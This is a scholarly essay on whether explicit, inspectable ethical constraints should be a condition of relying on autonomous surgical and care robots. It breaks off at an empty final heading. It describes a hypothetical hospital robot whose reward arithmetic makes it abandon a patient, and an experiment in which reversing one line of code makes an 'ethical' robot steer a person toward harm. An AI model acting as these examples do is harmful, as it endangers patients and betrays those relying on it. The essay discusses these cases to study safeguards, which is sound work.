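# Explicit Ethical Constraints in Autonomous Medical and Safety-Critical Systems as a Condition of Human Reliance

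## Autonomous systems, moral expectations and reliance

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Pacemakers and driverless taxis are existing examples, and engineers are working on robots that would look after old people at home or perform parts of an operation. People judge some of these systems' choices morally, such as whether to override a patient's refusal, whom to attend to first, and what to tell a relative. Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies how moral requirements could govern what a machine does. One proposal from the field is that operators (the clinicians, carers, drivers and others who hand a task to a system or supervise it) should rely on an autonomous system only if its planning contains written ethical constraints that people can inspect and check.

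Suppose a home-care robot finds the woman it looks after lying on the kitchen floor. It asks whether she wants help, and she tells it not to call anyone. The robot can call the emergency services, but it cannot be sure how badly she is hurt.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prototype from the ALMI project, a wheeled robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and is meant to call emergency support after a fall or a fire. The project team chose these two tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. International ethics frameworks then prompted the addition of a capability to check whether a fallen person assents to the call, and a rule that briefly delays the call if she refuses.

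### Safety requirements and moral expectations

Some of what people want from this robot is safety, such as not dropping the woman if it helps her up and not rolling over her hand. Engineers can quantify these requirements, for example as failures per thousand lifts, and test against them. Other demands are ethical, such as respecting a refusal, keeping a confidence and treating the sicker patient first. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable test for telling the two apart. It defines an ethical issue as one that calls for a judgement about what is right or good and that facts alone cannot settle. Even if the care robot had perfect sensors and could establish that the woman has no fracture and a 3% chance of concussion, reasonable people could still disagree about whether it should call.

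Standards bodies have roughly followed this division. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) contrasts ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots, with BS 8611, a British guide to ethical hazards such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. The paper also points out that ISO 13482 itself rests on the ethical principle that care robots must be safe, so safety and ethics are less separate than the two standards suggest. A safety requirement is probably a moral expectation that a profession has already agreed how to measure.

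In ordinary care work, good manners and safety are often hard to separate. Care-home staff interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) put residents' safety first, and one called it the care team's "top priority". The same study found that a robot should overtake people in the corridor without pushing them aside, and should approach a resident calmly to avoid an unpleasant surprise. This is polite, and it is also safer because a startled older resident may fall.

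Calling for help for the woman on the kitchen floor is the safer course but also the disrespectful one. Some designers try to avoid this conflict by assigning safety and respect to different parts of the software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a care robot with nine ethical rules, including when to encourage a person who has done too few repetitions of an exercise. Severe physical problems fall outside those rules and are handled by the robot's ordinary mission program. This division is tidy, but it depends heavily on what counts as "severe", and the woman disputes whether her fall does.

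### How much the machine does by itself

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) draws on an international technical report that divides the work of a medical system into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A machine can take over any of these and leave the rest to a person. For everyday use, surgical researchers simplify the scheme into six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), adapted from those for self-driving vehicles.

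Most surgical robots in use have little autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 such robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls the instruments throughout. Four could carry out a preset task (level 2), three could also draw up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon then reviews (level 3), and none ranked higher. Much of the recent news also concerns remote control. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery, a world first* describes a trial, published in July 2026, in which surgeons directed humanoid robots through two operations on large animals. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) announced the first human trial of robotic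 cataract surgery, with the surgeon Uday Devgan at the controls. Devgan expects surgeons to stay involved in every procedure even once the robot can work without hands-on control, according to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*.

Research prototypes go further. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical tested a system called SRT-H on eight gallbladders outside the body. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by MedicalBrief, it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, explained in Science Friday's *Robot gallbladder surgery* that the robot did only the middle of the operation's three large parts, which is to find the artery and the bile duct, put three clips on each, and cut between the clips.

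The work has since moved to living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports appendectomies on four live rabbits. The team had trained a policy (a plan that specifies what to do in every state the system may reach, in this case a neural network) on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on other rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. In three of the four rabbits, the policy completed the work from first grasp to electrically heated cut in 15 to 34 seconds of machine control. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped an arm at hand-over, before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. The result is impressive, but it covers only four animals on a single day, and the surgeon still had to press a key to tell the policy which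 phase of the operation it was in, because the automatic phase detector agreed with the surgeon only about a quarter of the time. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. A review of remote surgery, *From the operating room to the cloud*, describes the evidence for AI-driven autonomous surgery as predominantly preclinical.

It would be easy to conclude that autonomy in medicine lies in the future, and the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) took roughly that view: no healthcare system at the time was operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, think medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without naming them as such. Eye lasers cut the cornea as a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set them up. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators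 sense and act for years with no clinician in the loop, which they rate as level 5 "in all but name". (They also put bone-milling robots at level 4, where Lee and colleagues say level 3, so the levels depend a fair amount on who is rating.)

Outside medicine, Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The ALMI home-care robot is a prototype, but it would do its task with no professional in the room.

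A high level of autonomy does not by itself create hard moral choices. A pacemaker keeps a heart in rhythm and raises very few. An implanted defibrillator is no more sophisticated, but if a dying patient has asked doctors not to resuscitate, it will keep delivering shocks until somebody switches it off, and it will meet its safety requirement each time.

### Where a moral requirement can enter

The planner is the part of a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal. In SRT-H, for example, a high-level planner picks the next surgical step and a second model turns that choice into signals for the robot's arms, as *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* explains. The care robot's planner would compare options such as calling at once, asking again and then calling, messaging the woman's daughter, or waiting five minutes and checking on her.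 Designers can introduce the moral requirement to respect her refusal at four points.

- They can build it into the goal. Suppose they score an ambulance on its way at 10, an overridden refusal at −8 and doing nothing at 0. The planner then calls, because 2 beats 0. Respect for the refusal has a price, and a large enough benefit will always pay it.
- They can forbid an action. While the refusal stands, the call drops out of the list of things the planner may choose, whatever it would score.
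- They can rank plans, so that the planner first discards every plan with a worse moral breach than some other plan and only then looks at how well the remainder serve the task. If every option breaches something, this still yields an answer, where a set of flat prohibitions might leave the planner with nothing to do.
- They can leave the planner alone and put a monitor outside it, a separate program that blocks or changes an action on its way to the motors or the telephone.

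The rabbit experiment had an outside monitor of this kind. Current reached the cutting instrument only if the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it. Those are all safety checks, but a monitor built the same way can also enforce a moral requirement. Calinescu and colleagues propose keeping the care robot's guardrails separate from its core logic, so that when consent arrangements change, engineers can revise the guardrails without retraining the whole system.

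Another difficulty is deciding whose ranking to use. Winfield and Jirotka cite a survey on driverless cars in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect the passenger at all costs.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

Calinescu and colleagues also want the robot's training data to include labelled examples of falls with and without assent, so that it learns the difference. This is another way to get the behaviour, and it leaves behind no sentence that anyone can read. The philosopher James Moor gave the contrast its usual names in 2006, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its makers built it to. Moor's examples include the cash machine, which pays out the right sum without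 containing any representation of honesty, and the aircraft autopilot. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories and works with them, much as a chess program represents the position on the board and works out moves from it. (Moor had two further classes: machines that merely have ethical effects, and full ethical agents such as adult human beings.)

Two care robots might both hold back a call when a woman refuses it, one because of its training and the other because of a written rule. Someone watching could not tell which was which, but people can also examine the second robot's rule. The woman's daughter can read it and object to it, a lawyer can compare it with the law on consent, and an engineer can check whether the planner could ever break it.

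Researchers disagree about whether a machine that follows programmed moral rules is making ethical decisions. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019) documents a seminar at which the roboticist Raja Chatila argued that machines cannot make ethical decisions, because ethical discernment is more than computation. The philosopher Thomas Powers defended what he called coded ethics, in which people implement accepted moral rules for a specific context and the machine follows them without needing consciousness. Powers was willing to call the result a moral decision. An explicit ethical constraint is a moral requirement, written down separately from the task goal, that the planning must respect and that people can read. Making such constraints a condition of human reliance does not require settling this disagreement, because a planner can respect them without ethical discernment.

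### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the act of letting a system's choice stand without personally checking it, whereas trust is an attitude toward the system. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A nurse alone on a night shift may distrust an infusion pump but let it run anyway because there are eleven other patients to care for. A man may trust his mother's care robot and still phone her every evening to check that it is looking after her properly.

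The psychologist Bertram Malle told the same seminar that people distinguish capacity trust, the belief that a machine is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. The philosopher Andreas Matthias separated trust in a process from trust that the machine shares one's values, and held that certification can deliver only the first kind. Airline passengers, for example, trust a process. Few of them know anything about how the autopilot works, and Winfield and Jirotka attribute confidence in airliners partly to strict certification and public accident investigation.

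Operators' actions matter more to a patient than their feelings. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not relying on it when it is wrong. A carer can fail at this in two ways. She can stay home because the robot raised no alarm on a night when the woman has a concussion, or she can drive across town after every stumble, so that the robot saves no work. She can't know beforehand whether the robot will be right, but her reliance is justified if she has good reason at that point to expect it to be appropriate.

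It is usually clear afterwards whether a robot met a safety requirement, such as not dropping a woman it was lifting, but it may never become clear whether it met a moral expectation. If the robot respects her refusal of help, how she fares overnight doesn't show whether it chose correctly. Someone has to set a standard for judging the choice first, and a written constraint is one place to state it.

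### The question

Whether an inspectable ethical constraint is a condition of justified reliance on an autonomous system depends on what "condition" means. The constraint might be necessary, in which case no clinician should let the system's morally weighty choices stand without one, however good its record. It might be sufficient, but that is hard to believe of a robot that has an excellent rule about refusals and a camera that mistakes a rug for a person. It might be merely helpful, improving the odds of relying well or making mistakes easier to trace, while other grounds for reliance could do the same. Or it might reassure people without affecting whether they should rely on the machine. The answer could also differ between a bone mill and a care robot.

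Three rival views base reliance on something other than explicit ethical constraints. The first is that operators should judge a system by how it has behaved in trials and in use, whatever constraints it does or doesn't contain. The second is that a human should make the morally weighty decision, and the machine should advise or carry it out. The third is that the system should copy the priorities of the person who delegates to it, so that it chooses as she would have chosen.

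## The case for requiring explicit ethical guarantees

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have argued for explicit ethics in medical machines since the mid-2000s. In their chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), they hold that people will feel comfortable with healthcare robots only if the robots follow an acceptable ethical principle. They want the robots to choose every action by that principle, even returning to the charger, because a robot with a flat battery can't reach a patient who needs it. They also want designers to build machines that can behave only in acceptable ways, so that safe use doesn't depend on the user.

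Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield, who work in robot engineering, wrote *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* with Paul Bremner. The paper calls for ethical reasoning that can start an action when doing nothing would breach a principle, that people can inspect, and that engineers can verify. Dennis and Fisher work mainly on verification, and think a system that can damage a community's ethical values should meet the same standard of proof as one that can injure people. Winfield is best known in this area for his work on transparency, especially the "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's, whose log outsiders could examine after an accident.

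Calinescu and colleagues take the strictest position. Their process runs from listing a robot's capabilities to verifying that it follows its rules. In their diagram, failure at any stage bars deployment, though in the text they write "potentially". They count a cancelled project as a good outcome, whether the cause is disagreement over the rules, cost, or a robot that is no longer useful once it follows the rules.

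Supporters of the constraint differ on how necessary it is. Bremner and colleagues concede that a machine can reason ethically without being transparent or verifiable, and claim only that it will be more useful in the real world if it is both. Winfield is more doubtful, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper whose contributors write separately, is sceptical that it is wise to use such machines outside the laboratory at all. Winfield is probably best read as demanding that anyone who does build such a machine leave it open to scrutiny.

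### The Andersons' medical systems

The Andersons began with one common dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a clinician recommends, should the clinician try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal?

The Andersons scored each option on three duties from a standard theory of biomedical ethics, which were to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Each score recorded whether the option satisfied or violated the duty, and to which of two degrees. This gave 18 possible cases. The Andersons supplied ethicists' answers to four of them, and a learning program searched for a rule that fitted those answers. It started from the hypothesis that any action is preferable to any other, then added conditions until the rule covered the right answers and excluded the wrong ones. The resulting rule also gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases.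 Under this rule, clinicians should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

The Andersons put the rule into three systems. MedEthEx (2006) advised on dilemmas of this kind. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls it one of the first attempts at an explicitly ethical program and notes that it gave advice with reasons but took no action itself. EthEl (2008) reminded patients to take medication and decided when to tell an overseer that a patient had refused. The Andersons then installed EthEl in a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which could walk to the patient with the tablets, talk to the patient and email the overseer. They believe it was the first robot to choose actions by an ethical principle.

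Deriving a short rule from cases that a nurse can read is a real achievement. But the program used only 18 cases, and its rule does not cover the hardest judgement. The Andersons count a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of pressures such as lack of money, pain and irrational fear. Someone has to establish all this before the rule can apply, and doing so is most of the problem in the case of the woman on the kitchen floor, who may have hit her head.

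### Situations nobody tested

One argument for requiring explicit ethical guarantees is that a care robot will meet situations that no trial included. Good behaviour in the trials is weak evidence of how the robot will behave in those situations unless one knows what produced it. A general principle that the planner must follow also applies in untested situations, so an operator who knows the principle has a reason to rely on the robot in them.

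The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis defends the middle step in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). When a person passes a driving test, we assume that they understand traffic rules, can read other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. Passing the same test shows only that software can reproduce a competent driver's outputs under test conditions. Sifakis makes a similar argument about medical examinations. These comparisons prove little by themselves, since they assume that the human driver understands. Sifakis also reports stronger evidence from simulations, in which AI driving agents are inconsistent. An agent that gets through a complex intersection may fail at a simpler one, so an examiner cannot infer from its success on hard cases that it will handle easy ones, as they usually can with a person.

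The argument depends most on the Andersons' claim that general principles could cover any possible set of circumstances, including unanticipated ones. This claim is too strong. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Even a sufficiently broad principle helps only if the robot recognises the situation. For example, a rule about refusals has no effect when the speech recogniser misses the word "don't". Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they think one can show that it acts for the right reasons. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it still gives the operator evidence about the robot's reasons, which a test score doesn't.

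### Answering for a delegated choice

A clinician who hands a task to a machine remains answerable for it. She can properly answer only for terms she could know in advance, so she needs to know how the machine will handle the moral part of the task. Suppose a doctor lets a robot on the night round decide when to report a refused tablet, and a patient complains that it passed on something private. It would be a poor reply to say that the robot gets this right 98% of the time. The doctor would do better to explain that it reports a refusal only when missing the dose would cause harm, because the patient can at least argue with that rule.

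The philosopher Fabio Fossa, writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, observes that some tasks require moral agency when people do them, and that anyone who automates such a task also delegates the moral part. The Andersons add that machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the person legally responsible for a driverless car should know its ethics settings, even if that person only rides as a passenger.

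The argument assumes that answering for a choice requires knowing the terms on which it was made, which is doubtful. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they defend the prescription by pointing to trials. One reply is that a drug doesn't weigh a patient's wishes against her welfare. This seems right, but it means that the argument has force for a care robot and very little for a bone mill. Accounts also differ on who should be held responsible. The Andersons want the blame to fall on designers and builders, in which case the designers and their regulator need to read the rule and the clinician perhaps doesn't. Sifakis spreads responsibility over the organisations that design, deploy and operate a system, so the hospital would need to read it too.

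Knowing the rule may not be enough either. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot that serves three patients. Their requests don't say how urgent they are, so that nobody gains by exaggerating, and the robot has to estimate what each patient wants. A nurse who sees it pass a room can't tell from the rule alone whether the robot broke the rule or estimated that someone else was worse off. Baum and colleagues therefore want the robot to explain its choices as well.

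### Objecting before the harm

People can dispute a written rule while a robot is still being developed, but they can't judge a trained disposition until it shows in the robot's behavior, which may not happen until after trials. Charisi and colleagues think it unwise to leave users to discover a machine's ethics by trial and error. The Andersons consider it an advantage of principles that designers can change them and show them to users and overseers.

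An early rule for the care robot from Barcelona, for example, required the robot to call for help after a fall unless the person did not assent, in which case it forbade the call for several minutes. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never have called an ambulance for someone lying unresponsive on the floor. A software check of the written rules revealed this without a real or staged fall, and Calinescu and colleagues revised the rule so that the ban applies only to people who respond. A careful tester might have found the same fault by staging a fall, but only if they had thought of that case.

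Letting people inspect and correct a robot's ethical rules works only if those rules govern what the robot does. If the planner can depart from a rule, a family member who objects to it may correct the text without changing the robot's behavior. The argument also depends on people being able to read the rules. Charisi and colleagues suggest a standard markup language in which makers would code a robot's ethics for regulators. Inspectors could use this, but most families would need it translated into plain language.

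### Blame and punishment

People keep moral rules partly from conviction and partly because breaking them has consequences. A surgeon who ignores a patient's refusal of treatment, for example, may lose her licence. Charisi and colleagues point out that a machine's motivation to behave ethically comes entirely from designers, users and regulators, and that nobody can reinforce it afterwards as they can with a person. Sifakis argues that jailing a machine makes no sense. If the threat of punishment can't deter a machine, its makers have to build ethical constraints into it beforehand.

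Baum and colleagues use their hospital robot to show why they distrust relying on penalties written into a machine's rewards. The robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient in the room, but not to reach its charger afterwards. Suppose a rescue scores 100, a flat battery scores −10, and the expected number of later rescues is 1.5 if the robot recharges now and zero if it doesn't. Staying is worth 90 and leaving is worth 150, so the robot leaves the patient. Raising the value of a rescue to 1,000 doesn't help, because staying is then worth 990 and leaving is worth 1,500.

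Baum and colleagues conclude that designers need explicit constraints that rule some choices out in advance. They expect at least some ethicists to say that the robot should stay, and they doubt that anyone who watched it leave would trust it. A consequentialist could reply that leaving saves more lives, and the loss of trust is the only objection to this that the example provides. But the example shows that tuning the weights won't reliably produce a robot that stays.

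The argument is weakest where it moves from limits that are built in to limits that are written down. Training or a mechanical stop can also build in limits, and because a hospital can sue the manufacturer, the manufacturer has a motive to use whichever method works best. On its own, then, the argument supports only limits of some kind. The point about objecting in advance is needed to show why people should be able to read them.

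### Six interventions for medical agents

A recent proposal applies these ideas to AI agents built on large language models. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, describe a fictional agent treating a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Two lines of therapy have failed, and the patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. If the agent recommends palliative care, it overrides the patient's wishes. If it gives the third-line drug, the patient suffers severe side effects and dies. They propose six measures:

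- An ethical reasoning module reviews the agent's decisions, discusses them with the agent and keeps a structured record of the trade-offs. Regulators would have to approve the module.
- A practitioner, patient or proxy can reject a decision, and the system records who that person is. High-risk or irreversible steps trigger human intervention.
- A profile holds each patient's advance directives, values and wishes, and changes as the patient does.
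- Hospital ethics committees get tools and training for reviewing agents' decisions.
- An international consortium maintains an open collection of ethical scenarios for benchmarking.
- Regulators supervise time-limited trials in real clinics.

The reasoning module is the part closest to an explicit ethical constraint, but it is weaker than one. Bisson and colleagues ask it to reduce "ethical tension" through discussion and to leave an auditable trail. They don't say that the agent must obey the module, or that anyone must state beforehand which principle prevails in a case like the cancer patient's. The trail would help a hospital answer for a decision afterwards, but it would be less useful to a patient who wants to object before the decision takes effect.

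The other measures draw on the rival views. Benchmarks and supervised trials test performance, the override lets a human decide, and the preference profile comes closer to copying the priorities of the person concerned. The proposal is a short position paper with no trial results, so the case for the package rests on argument. But it suggests that people who design for real clinics may not want to rely on written ethics alone.

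### Keeping to settled cases

A narrower version of the requirement avoids having to choose whose ethics to write down. In the opening chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, the philosopher Tatjana Kochetkova proposes limiting medical machines, for now, to cases with strong professional consensus and letting only humans decide cases where experts disagree. She thinks most care situations are typical enough for machines to remain useful under this limit.

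The Andersons similarly would keep humans in the loop where the ethics is not agreed, though they think much of it is agreed in healthcare. Calinescu and colleagues are stricter and treat a disagreement that stakeholders can't resolve as grounds for cancelling the machine. Adam Poulsen, a researcher on care robots, bases the requirement on the robot's task. He thinks a care robot should adapt to its patient's values within predetermined situations, whereas a surgical robot should simply be safe, because making an ethical decision during surgery could disrupt the operation and injure the patient.

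The consensus version is the easiest to accept, but it helps least in disputed cases, which are the ones that make people want a guarantee. It also needs a machine that can recognise when a case is no longer typical. Professions agree that a competent adult may refuse help, but that agreement doesn't settle whether this woman on the floor is competent tonight. Handing the decision to a human also takes time. Kochetkova admits this difficulty with the example of a driverless car about to crash, which can't wait for a person and can't acceptably choose at random.

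### Turning the module round

Some critics think explicit ethics makes machines more dangerous. To avoid harming someone, a robot needs a model of what would harm them, and whoever controls the robot can use that model to harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one standing in for a person and the other acting as an assistant. The arena had a right button and a wrong one, and only the assistant robot had information about which was which.

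About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer considered five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either. It simulated where each option would leave both players and scored the outcomes by distance from the wrong button, from about 0.08 at the button to 0.92 half a metre away. Call the person's score *q*<sub>h</sub> and the assistant's own score *q*<sub>r</sub>. The assistant then chose the option with the highest value of *q*, and a single line of code defined *q*:

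- With *q* = *q*<sub>h</sub>, it pointed out the right button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.
- With *q* = *q*<sub>r</sub>, it went to the right button itself and ignored the person.
- With *q* = −*q*<sub>h</sub>, it directed a person who was heading for the right button to the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical remedy, in which the robot checks its rules against a secure server and shuts down if they don't match. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They look mainly to the law, arguing that regulation has to prevent unethical robots and that responsibility stays with human beings. They still favour building ethical robots. Charisi and colleagues, including Winfield, want the coded ethics to be readable by regulators and secured against tampering.

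A further reply is that the danger lies in the ability to predict what will hurt someone, and a good care robot needs much of that ability whether or not anyone writes its ethics down. A robot trained to be considerate also has this ability, and retraining could direct it towards harm without leaving a changed line of code for an inspector to find. Another reply is that the form of the constraint matters. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the duty into the robot's goal as a number to maximise, so adding a minus sign was enough to make the robot malicious. Reversing a prohibition has a less severe effect. If someone deletes "do not call while her refusal stands", the robot becomes disrespectful, but it doesn't acquire the aim of hurting her.

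These replies don't remove the risk, because an attacker who can delete a rule can usually rewrite the goal too. But they suggest that the misuse objection is more about who may edit the constraints, and who checks them afterwards, than about whether a robot should have them.

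## The case for relying on tested performance

Supporters of relying on tested performance claim that operators need good evidence of how a system behaves, and that once they have it, they don't need explicit ethical constraints built into the system. The first claim comes mainly from a debate about "black box" medical AI, whose workings nobody can follow. Most of that debate concerns diagnosis. The second claim comes from philosophers who write about robots.

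### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting mechanisms too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

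Some bioethicists conclude that medicine shouldn't demand a better understanding of computers than it demands of drugs. An experienced clinician's judgement can be as hard to trace as a neural network's output, and the network is easier to test. If an opaque model finds more cancers than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss cancers it could have found. On this view, the hospital should test the model on one clearly stated task, compare it with the care patients would otherwise get, and use it only for that task.

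This argument is persuasive for diagnosis. It also applies to some systems that act, because a drug is an intervention too, and a drug trial measures what happens to the people who take it. But the task has to be about as narrow as the condition for which a doctor may prescribe a drug. Checking a retina for disease is narrow enough, while looking after an old woman at home involves many tasks, and a trial of some of them doesn't cover the others.

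Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than average. This was accurate for the patients in the data, because doctors had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A planner that used the same prediction to allocate intensive care would have denied it to people with asthma. Critics of opaque models take this as a reason to examine how they work. Defenders reply that the network was accurate at the task it had learned, and that anyone using it for another task should test it on that task. The defenders seem right, but their reply means that a planner's actions need testing as well as its predictions.

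### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make the argument more exact. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor can't follow the calculation, but she can ask whether the developers checked it against known answers and experimental data, whether its results depend on some quirk of the model, how well it has performed in earlier use, and what experts think of it.

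They also doubt that looking inside a model would help. Software that displays a model's reasoning, for example as a heat map over an X-ray, is another algorithm that nobody can fully follow. Someone would have to show that the display is faithful, which raises the same problem again. (They aren't entirely consistent, since they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.) This regress is a real difficulty for displays that a second program produces, but less of one for a written constraint that the planner consults when it chooses, because that constraint is part of the decision process rather than a separate account of it.

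But Durán and Jongsma hold that although reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, it isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to deliberate, with patients where possible, before anyone acts. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) examine this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear.

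An autonomous planner has no such pause, because it either gives the antibiotics or withholds them. So the argument from reliable results doesn't apply to planning systems, and Durán and Jongsma don't intend it to. One could extend it by testing the planner's actions and recording what happens to the babies, but then someone has to decide how many needless courses of antibiotics are as bad as one missed infection.

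### Explanations of single predictions

Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi warned that explaining individual predictions can lead doctors to over-trust a model that is wrong. She thinks doctors would do better to know when a model is likely to fail, for instance because its training data came from a different population. Explanations would still be useful to people who audit the model for bias. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations after the fact give users only "ersatz understanding", since the opaque model still makes the decision.

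An explanation can also accompany a bad recommendation. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay Hackstadt wrote as a student intern for an ethics centre, describes a case from Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. The patient's cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but Watson recommended a drug meant only for cancers that have reached them, and cited a study showing that the drug works. Hackstadt puts rigorous validation first, but then prefers models that people can read from the start, such as decision trees, because recent research suggests that such models often lose little accuracy. If so, hospitals will have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one less often than this debate implies.

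These criticisms mostly don't apply to explicit ethical constraints. A heat map is a guess about why a model reached its result, whereas "do not call while her refusal stands" limits what the robot may do next. Some researchers also think explanations help to provide something that good trial results don't. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of a system.

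### Safe machines instead of moral ones

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) is the best-known defence of the claim that machines need no built-in ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions beyond safety, without human input at the time. They examine six reasons for building such robots and reject them all.

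Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's most useful distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't hurt anyone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision. They think most machines can continue to work in such situations without having a moral role.

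They argue that robots don't need moral reasoning to avoid hurting people, because engineers already have ways to prevent harm, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. They think that calling a safe robot "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them. They also argue that people can deal with the unpredictability of complex robots by restricting where the robots operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because all it can do is play Go. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

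This argument does apply to planning systems, but it has two gaps. First, some tasks give the system a moral role. Making a care robot safer, for example, doesn't settle whether it should override the fallen woman's refusal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that nobody should leave that choice to a robot. That reply is consistent, but it would mean giving up the claim that good test results are enough.

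The second gap is that they argue against moral reasoning, which an explicit constraint doesn't require. A rule against calling during a refusal is less like a conscience than like a lawnmower's guard, a fixed limit that people have added and can inspect. Someone could accept most of their paper and still require written constraints.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months.

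The developers' trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained complete results for 819. The software flagged 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The developers had set pass marks in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

This is probably the best case for relying on tested performance. The system answers one question about a common disease, specialists largely agree on the right answer, and the patient can still decline the referral. A written ethical principle inside the software would seem to add little.

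### Utah's prescription renewals

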